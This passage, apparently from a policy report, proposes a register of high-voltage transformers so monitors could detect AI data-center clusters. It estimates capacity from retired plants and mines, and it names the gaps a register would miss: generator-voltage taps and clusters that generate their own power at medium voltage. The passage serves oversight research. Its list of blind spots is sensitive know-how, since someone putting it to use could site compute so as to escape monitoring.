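A more ambitious step would be to register every high-voltage transformer, with its serial number, ratings, location, owner and current use. Owners would have to report when they moved, sold, retired or scrapped one. The register would address several problems that make order books unreliable, because it would cover used and spare transformers, units ordered for canceled projects, and units a company bought years before choosing a site. It would also make replacement orders easier to interpret, because a monitor could check what had happened to the old transformer.

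Compiling it would be a large task because many transformers are decades old, some of their makers no longer exist, and mines and factories may have poor records. A monitor could start with units of 100 MVA or more and the sites on the watch list.

To show the cluster, a transformer register would have to include customers' equipment as well as utilities'. A register based on PPL's assets, for example, would leave out the data center's own substations at Susquehanna. The register would also need to record who uses the power, because when a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data center, the transformers, their location and even their owner can stay the same.

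In the middle estimate for the United States, clusters could use 7.3 GW without new high-voltage transformers. Retired coal plants, smelters and mines account for 6.8 GW of that, and a complete register would cover the equipment at those sites. The other 0.5 GW comes from taps at generator voltage, which the register would miss unless it also recorded what was connected to each generator. It would also miss all the clusters that generate their own power at medium voltage, which may soon outnumber the rest. To find those clusters, a monitor would need a similar register of engines, small turbines and fuel cells.
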